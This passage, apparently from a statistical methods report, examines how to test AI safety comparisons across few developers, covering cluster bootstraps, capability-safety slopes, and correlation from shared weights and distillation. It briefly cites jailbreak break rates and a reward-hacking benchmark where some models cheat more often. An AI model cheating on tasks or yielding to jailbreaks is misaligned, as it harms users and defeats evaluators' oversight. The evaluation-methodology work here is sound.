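Numerical work suggests that the first term alone is a valid bound. This term describes the case where the smaller group's averages are all much noisier than the rest. The group then ranks above the rest whenever all its averages happen to be high. Each is high with probability one half, which gives the quarter for two noisy developers.

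The bound determines which tests are possible at all:

| Clusters in each group | Upper bound on false alarms, strictest test |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 17.2% |
| 4 and 4 | 9.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 4.6% |
| 6 and 6 | 2.3% |

A one-sided test at the 10% level needs at least four clusters in each group, one at the 5% level needs five, and a two-sided test at the 5% level needs six. Even with enough clusters, the stricter threshold can make a difference between the groups harder to detect. With four clusters against four, there are 70 possible groupings. An ordinary one-sided 10% test rejects if the real grouping is among the top seven, and Hagemann's version rejects only if it is among the top two. With five against five at the 5% level, the real grouping has to be among the top three of 252 instead of the top twelve. The gap between the two thresholds shrinks quickly as the groups grow. With nine clusters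 in each, running the ordinary test at the 9% level is enough for a robust 10% test.

Hagemann concludes from theory and simulations that the test performs well with at least four treated clusters and a similar number of untreated ones, and that it handles large differences in variability between clusters particularly well. In the simulations, neither this test nor Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller's t-test on cluster-level estimates has more power in every situation.

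None of this helps with the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic with everyone else. A group of two can reach the top by chance a quarter of the time, however many developers are in the other group, so no adjusted threshold gives a usable test. The split by open weights, three developers against four, has a bound of 14.8%, which is too high even for a test at the 10% level. An evaluator would need about ten developers, divided evenly by a criterion fixed in advance, before the adjusted test could reject at the 5% level. Hagemann also assumes normality, which comes from averaging many observations within each cluster. That is hard to claim for a company like xAI, which has only one model in the ranking.

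## Relating safety to capability when developers' model ranges differ

A model's capability varies within a developer, unlike the developer's name. Most companies sell strong models alongside cheaper, weaker ones, and each generation usually outperforms the last. An evaluator can therefore test whether more capable models are safer by comparing models from the same developer, and every developer with at least two models adds some evidence. This avoids the problem of singling out one company. But the range of capability is wider for some developers than for others, which matters for a test that relies on similar regressors in every cluster.

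*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, tentatively suggests that more capable models tend to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) slightly better. It attributes the large improvements to targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* similarly reports that reasoning models score far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. Investment is an obvious confounder. A company with a large budget can afford both a stronger model and better safeguards, so capability and safety may be correlated across companies even if capability has no effect on safety.

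Gray Swan publishes two benchmarks that suit the question. Each covers 54 models and measures how often a jailbreak attack obtains help with chemical or biological weapons within one attempt. The tracker also carries scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester whose index could serve as the measure of capability. The tracker's front page gives both misuse rates for three of the models:

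| Model | Developer | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Three models are too few for a regression, and they allow only one comparison within a developer because only OpenAI has two models. Astra's rates are lower than Sol's by 0.9 and 0.4 points on the two benchmarks. With one developer, the bootstrap has only two sign patterns, which tie, so p = 1. Using both benchmarks doesn't double the evidence because they test the same models from the same developer.

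Some comparisons contain no such pair. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared one model from each of four developers. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These results may be useful to a buyer, but they cannot separate the effect of a model's capability from everything else about its developer.

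### What each developer contributes

Take one observation per model, with y its break rate and x its capability score, and include developer fixed effects, meaning a separate intercept for each developer. Only differences within developers then count. With the coefficient on capability forced to zero, each residual is a model's break rate minus its developer's average. Developer g's contribution to the estimate is

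s_g = Σ(x − x̄_g)(y − ȳ_g) = b_g · S_g, with S_g = Σ(x − x̄_g)²,

where b_g is the slope of a line fitted to that developer's models alone and S_g measures how widely their capability ranges. The estimated coefficient is the sum of the s_g divided by the sum of the S_g.

Here is an invented set of 21 models from seven developers. The slope is the percentage-point change in the break rate per point of capability.

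| Developer | Capability scores | Spread S_g | Slope b_g | Contribution s_g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 1,000 | −0.10 | −100 |
| 2 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 500 | −0.12 | −60 |
| 3 | 45, 50, 55, 60 | 125 | −0.30 | −37.5 |
| 4 | 40, 50, 60 | 200 | −0.05 | −10 |
| 5 | 50, 60 | 50 | −0.20 | −10 |
| 6 | 40, 44 | 8 | +0.50 | +4 |
| 7 | 70 | 0 | none | 0 |

Dividing the sum of the contributions, −213.5, by the sum of the spreads, 1,883, gives a coefficient of −0.113. A model that scores 20 points higher breaks about 2.3 percentage points less often.

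Developer 7 contributes nothing to the slope estimate, because its intercept fits its only model exactly. The same would be true of a developer with several equally capable models. Reversing the sign of a zero contribution has no effect, so the seven developers have only 64 distinct sign patterns, not 128. Software may still count seven clusters, in which case it will compare the ordinary cluster-robust statistic with a threshold of 2.45 instead of the 2.57 for six.

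The absolute values of the contributions add up to 221.5. Only four sign patterns give a total at least as large in size as the real one: the real pattern, the one in which all the signs agree, and their mirror images. The unstudentized test therefore gives p = 4/64 = 0.0625. Developer 6's two models differ by only four points in capability and two points in break rate, but if its slope were negative, p would be 0.031. As in the first example with six developers, p falls below 0.05 only if all six slopes agree in sign, even if one of them rests on almost no variation in capability.

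The studentized test gives p = 2/64 = 0.031 for the same data. Its standard error measures how far each contribution lies from the value a common slope predicts, and it is slightly smaller in the real data than in the pattern where all the signs agree. The two forms of the test can therefore give p-values on opposite sides of 5%, and with six clusters the studentized form has the weaker guarantee.

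### Intercepts and release dates

Developer 1's capability scores span 40 points and developer 6's span four. With developer fixed effects, the regressor conditions of Canay and colleagues allow this difference. Assumption 2(iii) requires only that capability vary within each developer, and Assumption 2(iv) holds automatically because the developer intercepts are the only controls.

Canay and colleagues simulated a case like this, in which the regressor's spread grew from cluster to cluster and was 2.8 times as large in the eighth as in the first. They tested a true null hypothesis at the 10% level with 300 observations per cluster. With an intercept for each cluster, the unstudentized test rejected the null in 7.0% of datasets with four clusters and in 9.7 to 10.1% with five to eight. With one common intercept, it rejected the null in 12.3 to 17.7% of datasets.

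A common intercept causes trouble because average capability differs between developers. In the invented data, it ranges from 42 at developer 6 to 70 at developer 7. The restricted residuals are then the models' errors minus the average error of all 21 models. Each developer's bootstrap term therefore includes that average multiplied by the developer's total deviation from the overall mean capability. These extra pieces cancel in the real total, but they don't cancel after random sign changes, so they remain in the artificial totals.

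Leaving out the intercepts also brings back the confounding by budget. Developers with one model would contribute again, but only to comparisons between developers. Canay and colleagues warn that their conditions are hard to satisfy when the regressor is constant within a cluster, as it always is for a developer with one model.

Fixed effects remove only what stays the same at a developer. Spending on safeguards has probably grown over time, so a company's later models may be both more capable and better protected. An analyst would naturally control for the release date, but 2(iv) then becomes demanding because it requires capability to rise with the date at the same rate within every developer.

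Suppose developer 1 released its five models at six-month intervals, each scoring 10 points higher than the last, a rise of 20 points a year. Developer 2 released its models scoring 50 and 70 on the same day and those scoring 60 and 80 a year later, a rise of 10 points a year. A single date coefficient fits neither developer, so any error in the estimated effect of the date enters both developers' bootstrap terms and no longer cancels once the bootstrap flips the signs.

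Giving each developer its own date coefficient restores the condition but discards much of the information about capability. Developers 5 and 6 drop out if their two models have different release dates, since an intercept and a date slope fit two points exactly. Developer 1 has the most models and the widest range, but it drops out too because its capability is an exact linear function of the date, so the two effects can't be separated. A small model and a large one released on the same day are more informative here than a long series of flagships, so Developer 2, which releases stronger and weaker models together, keeps 400 of its spread of 500.

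### How badly the test fails when the conditions do not hold

A common date coefficient may still be tolerable if the false-alarm rate stays close to its nominal level. The closest published guide is a pair of simulations in which Canay and colleagues broke their own conditions. One has three regressors whose covariances differ at random between clusters. The other has two regressors, with different means and covariances in the two halves of the clusters. Cluster intercepts repair 2(iv) in both, but 2(iii) fails either way. These are the false-alarm rates at a nominal 10%, with 300 observations per cluster:

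| Regressors, intercepts and statistic | 4 clusters | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, own intercepts, unstudentized | 12.3% | 15.1% | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Three, own intercepts, studentized | 12.3% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| Three, common intercept, unstudentized | 30.1% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 26.1% |
| Three, common intercept, studentized | 22.0% | 19.4% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Two, own intercepts, unstudentized | 13.5% | 17.2% | 15.9% | 12.8% |
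| Two, own intercepts, studentized | 13.4% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Two, common intercept, unstudentized | 14.7% | 24.4% | 17.6% | 13.8% |
| Two, common intercept, studentized | 17.1% | 25.1% | 17.7% | 12.6% |

Most of the excess rejections come from omitting the intercepts. With intercepts included, the unstudentized test rejected in 11.6 to 17.7% of datasets across both designs, including runs with only 50 observations per cluster. That is still too often, but an analyst could allow for it by treating a p-value just below the threshold as inconclusive. The studentized test did slightly better in nearly every case with intercepts, so it is probably the better choice when the regressors are known to differ, despite its weaker guarantee when they are similar.

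Larger clusters did not lower the unstudentized test's rejection rate. With three regressors, five clusters and a common intercept, the test rejected in 37.2% of datasets with 50 observations per cluster and 39.1% with 300.

### Checking the regressors

An analyst can check the regressor conditions before looking at any break rates. Canay and colleagues suggest comparing the clusters' second-moment matrices, which hold the average squares and products of the regressors after removing the controls. If the condition holds, the matrices are roughly multiples of one another.

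They demonstrate the check on a study of China's Great Famine by Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, which relates deaths to grain production in 19 provinces between 1953 and 1982. The two regressors are the logarithm of predicted grain production and the same variable switched on only in famine years. For two of the provinces the entries are:

| | Beijing | Tianjin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
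| Average square, grain production | 0.302 | 0.228 | 1.3 |
| Average product | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.1 |
| Average square, famine-year grain production | 0.987 | 0.012 | 82 |

The three ratios should be about equal, but one is more than 80. Other pairs of provinces gave similar results. Canay and colleagues conclude that the condition does not appear to hold and advise caution in using the bootstrap on these data.

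Adding province intercepts raised the unstudentized p-value for the effect of grain production in famine years from 0.070 to 0.321 in one version of the analysis and from 0.056 to 0.297 in another. Studentizing also raised the p-value, from 0.046 to 0.081 in the main version with intercepts.

For AI developers the calculation takes a few minutes. List each model's capability and release date, subtract the developer's averages, and average the squares and the products. The invented developers 1 and 2 give:

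| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average square, capability | 200 | 125 | 1.6 |
| Average product of capability and date | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Average square, date in years | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The ratios differ, though far less than for Beijing and Tianjin. If the date is only a control, it is enough to make a weaker check that capability rises with the date at a similar rate at every developer. Dividing the average product of capability and date by the average square of the date gives that rate, which is 20 points a year at developer 1 and 10 at developer 2. A developer that released all its models on one day passes automatically because its release date does not vary.

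Canay and colleagues give no cutoff for how different the matrices may be. An analyst can get a more direct answer by keeping the real capabilities and dates, generating random break rates that do not depend on capability, and counting how often the test rejects over several thousand repetitions. MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes*, use the same idea to test the effects of imaginary laws. The answer depends on the assumptions about the errors, so trying several is worthwhile.

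### Thousands of runs do not make a large cluster

The theory for a few large clusters assumes that each cluster has many observations. AI evaluations seem to meet this requirement easily. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%).

That is about 219,000 attempts per model. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a typical model's break rate would be around 0.04 percentage points. They aren't quite independent, since one person makes many attempts and only 1,179 people achieved a break. The models' rates ran from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nearly all the variation is therefore between models, and more attempts would not reduce it.

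To see what this does to the theory, let developer g have M models with R runs each. Let e be a model's own error, the part of its true break rate that capability and the developer's intercept do not explain, and let v be the chance error of a single run. The developer's contribution, added up over runs, contains

R · Σ x̃e + Σ x̃v,

where x̃ is capability minus the developer's average, and the sums run over models and over runs respectively. Assumption 2(i) divides this by the square root of the number of observations, here √(MR), and requires the result to tend to a normal variable. The part with v behaves well. The part with e equals √R · Σ x̃e/√M, which grows without limit as runs are added. The condition therefore fails if "large cluster" means many runs.

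Using one break rate per model removes the factor R but leaves a sum over M model errors. A normal limit for that sum requires many models per developer, but developers have few. Even if only ten developers had made the 54 models in Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks, they would average 5.4 each.

More runs are still worthwhile where run noise is large. On the reward-hacking benchmark, Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Extra runs would narrow that interval considerably, but Anthropic would still have only three models in the ranking.

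Without a normal limit, the test can still rely on symmetry. Because x̃ sums to zero within each developer, the bootstrap terms equal the true contributions exactly, as they did in the Dreadnode experiment. The symmetry is easiest to see for a developer with two models. If capability has no effect, swapping the two models' errors reverses the sign of the developer's contribution. The contribution is therefore symmetric around zero if either model could equally well have had the other's error.

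With more models the symmetry can fail. Suppose each developer has three older models of equal capability and one much stronger flagship, and most models are hard to break but a few are very easy. A very easy one is more likely to be one of the three older models than the flagship, so slopes tend to be negative even if capability doesn't matter. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, a common model of such skewness, each slope is negative with probability 58%. The slopes of six developers then all have the same sign 4.3% of the time instead of 3.1%, which is still below 5%. But with five developers, a one-sided test of the claim that more capable models are safer gives false alarms 6.5% of the time instead of 3.1%. Using the log odds of the break rate would reduce the skewness.

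### Developers of very unequal size

Developer 1 accounts for 53% of the total spread in the invented data and developer 6 for 0.4%. Economists find the same imbalance in data on American states, and MacKinnon and Webb studied how much it matters. They simulated 2,000 observations in 50 clusters, with cluster sizes either equal or proportional to the states' populations. In the proportional version, California has 12% of the sample, eleven states have less than 0.5% each, and the largest cluster is about sixty times the size of the smallest. For each combination of within-cluster correlations, they generated 400,000 datasets in which the regressor had no effect.

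| False alarms at the 5% level | 50 equal clusters | 50 state-sized clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust standard error, t distribution | 5.0 to 6.7% | 5.7 to 10.7% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 4.9 to 5.1% | 5.0 to 5.3% |

The cluster-robust test performed worst when the regressor was constant or nearly constant within each state. MacKinnon and Webb also tried replacing the 50 in the t distribution with an "effective number" of clusters, which falls when clusters are unequal. This overcorrected in the data with state-sized clusters, lowering the false-alarm rate to between 2.1% and 5.2%.

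The bootstrap worked well with unequal clusters, but these simulations have 50 clusters. They also use a common intercept, which did so much harm with five clusters. The bootstrap doesn't need Canay and colleagues' regressor conditions when there are many clusters, so good results for 50 unequal states are weak evidence about seven unequal developers. Like Canay and colleagues, MacKinnon and Webb found that adding observations without adding clusters barely changed false-alarm rates.

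With a few developers, unequal model ranges mainly reduce power. Suppose each extra point of capability truly lowers the break rate by 0.2 percentage points, and the models' own errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3 points. Developer 1's slope then has a 98% chance of the right sign, but developer 6's has only a 57% chance. The chance that the first five developers all have the right sign is 40%, and including developer 6 lowers it to 23%, which is the power of the unstudentized 5% test. A t-test that treated the models' errors as independent would detect the effect about three quarters of the time, but it would assume there is none of the correlation that clustering is meant to allow for.

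Dropping developer 6 would leave five contributing developers, too few for a two-sided 5% test to reject. Testing a third model from developer 6 would, if it scored 70, raise that developer's spread from 8 to 531 and the test's power from 23% to 37%. Testing a second model from developer 7, at a different level of capability, would create a seventh contributing developer. The test could then reject even with a reversal at the smallest contributor alone.

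### When the slope differs between developers

All of this assumes the same slope for every developer, which is doubtful. *10 Key Insights* reports that risk changed differently across model families over a year. Risk stayed low for the GPT and Claude families. It rose early and then fell in several areas for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, while Grok's loss-of-control risk and Hunyuan's biological risk rose sharply. These are trends over time rather than slopes on capability, but they make a common slope hard to believe. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports that the effectiveness of safeguards varies greatly with the provider, the type of request and whether the weights are open.

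If slopes differ across developers, the regression estimates a weighted average of them, with weights proportional to the spreads S_g. In the invented data, developers 1 and 2 have 80% of the weight. Adding or removing one of developer 1's older models would change the weights, and therefore the hypothesis being tested, even if no developer's true slope changed. A zero average could also mean that capability improves safety at some developers and harms it at others.

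As with the Dreadnode prompts, Canay and colleagues' conditions fail for the average slope when the true slopes differ across developers, so the safer null hypothesis is that capability is unrelated to the break rate at every developer. Rejecting it shows that the two are related at one or more developers. Finding out which ones requires each developer's slope, reported with the number of models used to estimate it, because an average can hide a developer whose strongest models are the easiest to break.

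## Developers whose models share data, weights or outputs

All the tests so far assume that developers are independent. Their models may behave alike, but knowing how one developer's result departs from the average must not help predict how another's does. This assumption is doubtful in AI, because developers build on each other's models, train on each other's outputs and collect much of the same text from the web.

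### Shared weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Two companies in a safety comparison may therefore be selling models descended from the same one, whether or not they disclose it.

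Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, show how to detect from the weights whether one model began as a copy of another. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their numbering is arbitrary, since renumbering them consistently leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If model B began as a copy of model A, unit 17 in B will still resemble unit 17 in A after much further training. If the two began from separate random weights, the numbering will not match. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and checks whether their numbers agree. With so many units, the p-value for two related models can be as low as 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest positive number the computer's arithmetic can represent.

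The researchers tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, including those with Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Among larger models, the test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 2 70B gave p = 0.57. An analyst who grouped models by weights alone would therefore put Mistral's model with Llama 2 and leave out Meta's later model.

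A high p-value is weak reassurance, though, because the tests count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different starting weights, and the tests correctly treated them as independent. The tests would also treat a model trained on another model's outputs as independent of it. Running them requires the models' weights, which most of the companies in a safety ranking keep secret.

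### Shared outputs and shared text

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which doesn't require access to its weights. OpenAI alleges that Moonshot did this on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* describes Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, using GPT-6 Astra to extract its capabilities.

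Neither report shows that safety behaviour transfers along with capabilities, and Gray Swan's reward-hacking results suggest that it need not. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in that ranking, and the open-weight models, including Moonshot's, cheated far more often. If Moonshot did train on OpenAI's outputs, its models did not acquire a low cheating rate from them.

Researchers have measured the resemblance between developers mostly on questions with right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13%. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage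 points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger one, so most of the similarity was also present between models from different companies.

These figures can't be used as the correlation between developers in a safety comparison. All models tend to give some of the same wrong answers, and this shared part cancels when every developer's models are tested on the same questions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how similar two models are after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. Among the 130 models studied, the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. The chance baseline assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so two models that pick the same tempting wrong answer still count as similar. The paper compares only models from different developers to exclude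 the effects of distillation, but this works only if developers don't distill from each other's models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, handle tempting wrong answers better. For each pair among 38 models from 20 providers, they use the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, and count only agreement beyond that. They measure diversity using file compression. If two models' replies to ordinary chat prompts compress much better together than separately, the models probably build their replies in similar ways. They subtract whatever the replies' length and mix of characters would explain. With capability and similarity of meaning held fixed, more diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average partial correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31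 to −0.12).

That is a modest association, and Tieman and Markou think one reason is that current models lack diversity, which they suspect comes from common training data, similar methods and possibly distillation. They also write that the number of providers or model families is a poor guide to whether a set of models will fail together. Their 95% interval for the average reflects only the variation between the ten benchmarks. When they instead resampled the 38 models separately for each benchmark, the interval excluded zero on four of the ten. This resampling still treats models from the same provider as independent.

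The closest evidence on safety itself comes from an older generation of models. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 models from 14 organisations on 57 safety datasets. Models from the same organisation had more similar profiles of strong and weak tasks than models from different ones, which supports clustering by developer. But GLM, DeepSeek, Yi and Qwen, which are Chinese-English models from four different companies, also formed a group.

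### Is the developer the right cluster at all?

Models with a shared origin can still behave differently. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models built on Llama 3.1 8B. One was Meta's own version, two came from the Tülu project, and DeepSeek had trained the fourth on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. In each of 1.6 million short exchanges, one model replied to a forum post, another responded to that reply, and a program checked the response for hedging phrases.

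The four models hedged in 40%, 28%, 29% and 20% of their replies to Meta's version. The DeepSeek version hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself and in 16% of its replies to a Tülu model. This 18-point difference was larger than any comparable difference the researchers found between four models from different families.

Hedging is not a safety metric, and the program's agreement with a language-model judge on these replies was only fair. The finding also doesn't hold on every measure. When models replied directly to the post, the hedging rate varied by up to 19.5 points between recipes on the stricter scoring and by up to 23.4 points between families. Still, those four rates make it hard to argue that sharing a base model is enough to make models a cluster.

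The choice of cluster probably has to depend on the metric. Later training largely determines refusals and hedging, so for those metrics it makes sense to group models by who ran that training, usually the developer. For errors that come from the original training text, it is probably better to group models by base model, even when different companies fine-tuned them. Splitting one developer's models into families is harder to defend, since the same staff and data often shape how several families are trained.

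### What correlation does to the test

Suppose each developer's effect has variance σ² and every pair of effects has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is then Gσ² from the developers themselves plus G(G − 1)ρσ² from the pairs, and dividing by G² gives the variance of the mean:

σ²(1 + (G − 1)ρ) / G.

With six developers and ρ = 0.3, the factor in brackets is 2.5, so the variance is 2.5 times what it would be if the developers were independent. The six developers give the same precision as 6/2.5 = 2.4 independent ones. Adding more developers helps little, because the variance never falls below ρσ². At this correlation, even an unlimited number of developers would give the same precision as only 3.3 independent ones.

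The bootstrap misses the extra variance because it draws a random sign independently for each developer, so the products between developers average out to zero. The ordinary cluster-robust standard error underestimates the variance further because it measures the scatter of the six effects around their mean, and whatever the developers have in common moves the mean without adding to the scatter. This lowers the variance estimate by a further factor of 1 − ρ, so the true variance is 2.5/0.7 = 3.6 times the estimate.

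For the wild cluster bootstrap with six equally large developers, the false-alarm rate is easy to compute, since the 5% test rejects only if all six effects have the same sign. With normal effects that average zero, this happens as follows:

| Correlation ρ between developers | Variance relative to independence | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 16% |
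| 0.5 | 3.5 | 29% |

A correlation of 0.06 between developers is enough to push the false positive rate above 5%. Adding developers raises the rate further, because it increases the test's apparent precision but adds little information. With 20 developers and a correlation of 0.3, the test rejects a true null hypothesis nearly half the time.

An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a single experiment, because six effects that agree would look the same whether the intervention works or the developers trained on the same text. An evaluator could estimate ρ by repeating the comparison with many interventions and checking whether the developers' responses vary together, but nobody seems to have done this for safety metrics.

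### Which shared influences cancel

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the effects under test, which may be much lower than the correlation between the models' general behaviour. For example, if web text full of exploits raises every model's cheating rate by ten points both with and without an anti-cheating prompt, the prompt's measured effect stays the same. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, note that cluster fixed effects remove a common shock in the same way, but that some correlation usually remains in real data.

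In an experiment that tests the effect of a prompt, the dependence that remains between models comes from a shared response to that prompt. Models trained on the same outputs may all have learned to obey a certain kind of instruction, in which case their scores would change in similar ways.

Sharing data, weights or outputs affects some claims from the Dreadnode experiment but not others. If the severe prompt has no effect on any model, the changes are only chance differences between runs, which are independent however closely related the models are. The p-value of 0.016 against that hypothesis is therefore still valid. Sharing can weaken the evidence for the broader claim that the prompt works on average across developers like these. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, all seven changes would point the same way by chance 13% of the time instead of 1.6%. That probability stays below 5% only up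 to a correlation of about 0.12.

In a comparison between groups of developers, an influence that all developers share equally cancels from the gap, and a uniform correlation ρ reduces the gap's variance by the factor 1 − ρ. Influences that follow the grouping can make the test misleading. In the split of seven companies by open weights, the open group was Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. If those three had all learned from one source and their rates were perfectly correlated as a result, they would amount to one draw against four. They would rank above the other four by chance one time in five, but the permutation test would give a p-value of 1/35.

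Sharing between developers can also distort the slope of safety on capability. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that, across companies, the strongest models resemble each other most. If the strongest models share a source that the cheaper models lack, that source tilts every developer's slope in the same direction, and developer intercepts don't remove the effect.

Using the same model to grade every developer's answers can also make their results dependent. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice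 version. A judge that favours similar models would shift the rates of several developers at once. The shift cancels out of a before-and-after comparison if the judge is equally lenient in both conditions, but it biases a ranking of developers. Using judges from two unrelated developers, and having people check a sample for each pair of judge and model, would reveal most of the bias.

### Merging developers

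The obvious remedy is to put related developers into one cluster. In the first example, the six developers had changes of −30, −26, −22, −18, −9 and +3 points. If the second and third had trained on the first one's outputs, the merged cluster would contribute −78, and the other three would still contribute −18, −9 and +3. Four of the 16 sign patterns then give a total at least as large in size as the real one, −102, so p rises from 0.0625 to 0.25. Even if the +3 had been −3, p would be 0.125, which is the lowest value possible with four clusters, so the test can never reject at the 5% level.

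The Dreadnode result for the severe prompt is slightly less sensitive to merging developers. Merging any two of the seven leaves six clusters, all with the same sign, and gives p = 0.031. One more merger raises p to 0.0625.

Merging also requires the remaining clusters to be independent of each other. That is reasonable for an isolated link such as the one between Miqu and Llama 2, but distillation and borrowing form chains. If Moonshot learned from OpenAI and an American company built on Moonshot's weights, all three belong in one cluster, and shared web text links the other developers to them. Applying the rule consistently would leave a single cluster, and the test could not be run. For weak, diffuse links, it is more useful to keep the developers separate and report how large ρ could be before the result disappears, such as the 0.12 for the severe prompt.

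### Clustering by task as well

Two-way clustering allows for correlation both within developers and within tasks. The analyst adds the variance clustered by developer to the variance clustered by task, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of developer and task, because the first two both include it. The estimate therefore includes products of residuals from different developers if they come from the same task.

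Two-way clustering by developer and task helps if different developers' models respond similarly to particular tasks. It does little about distillation or common training text, because a habit that many models share shows up on all the tasks. The habit can therefore correlate one developer's results on one task with another developer's results on a different task, and two-way clustering leaves out the products of residuals for those pairs. A comparison of seven companies on 23 tasks also still has only seven developer clusters.

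### Testing for the level of clustering

An analyst might hope to test for the right level of clustering rather than argue about it. MacKinnon and colleagues compare two estimates of the variance, one using fine clusters and one using the coarser clusters that contain them. The estimates differ by products of contributions from different fine clusters within the same coarse cluster. If the fine clusters are independent, these products average zero. The test divides their sum by its standard error and, when testing for positive correlation, rejects independence at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645.

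With developers as the fine clusters there are very few products. Merging six developers into four by forming two pairs gives two of them, ab and cd. Apart from small-sample factors, the statistic is

(ab + cd) / √(a²b² + c²d²),

which can never exceed √2 = 1.41. The test cannot reject, however closely the paired developers resemble each other. Merging three developers into one cluster gives three products and a maximum of 1.73, so rejection requires three nearly equal contributions. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a bootstrap version when clusters are few, which replaces the threshold of 1.645 but still has only two or three products to work with. A test against one cluster of all six is impossible, because the contributions add up to zero by construction.

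The test is more useful at the model level, for checking whether models from the same developer are independent, because five models from one developer give ten pairwise products. But it needs more models than most comparisons include. In simulations with ten coarse clusters (here, developers), its power rose greatly when the number of fine clusters (here, models) went from 20 to 40. Gray Swan's reward-hacking ranking has 20 models.

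Two alternatives treat the number of coarse clusters as fixed. Ibragimov and Müller's test usually requires a separate estimate within each coarse cluster, which is impossible if the variable under test doesn't vary within the cluster. It can also reject far too often when each coarse cluster contains few fine ones. A randomization test by Yong Cai needs large fine clusters.

Failing to reject the finer level of clustering is also a poor reason to choose it. MacKinnon and colleagues simulated data with 12 coarse and 96 fine clusters and used the test result to choose the standard error. When the correlation within coarse clusters was moderate, the test often failed to detect it, and the resulting 95% intervals covered the true value less than 95% of the time. Testing at the 20% level instead of 5% reduced the problem. The result can also differ between coefficients in one regression. In data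 on Tennessee schools, the test rejected clustering by classroom in favour of clustering by school for the effect of small classes, but not for the effect of a teacher's aide.

They suggest reporting results for every level of clustering that seems plausible. For the six developers, that means reporting both the p-value of 0.0625 with all six separate and the p-value of 0.25 with the first three merged.

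## Other tests for few clusters, applied to the same six developers

The p-value of 0.0625 for the six developers comes from one test, and another might use the same data better. Economists have proposed several tests for small numbers of clusters. Most need only one estimate per developer, here the changes of −30, −26, −22, −18, −9 and +3 points. Several of these tests give p = 0.019.

### A t-test on six numbers

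Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, propose estimating the effect separately in each cluster and then running an ordinary t-test on the estimates. The six changes have a mean of −17, and their squared deviations sum to 740. The variance is 740/5 = 148, the standard error of the mean is √(148/6) = 4.97, and t is −3.42. With 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.019, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −29.8 to −4.2 points.

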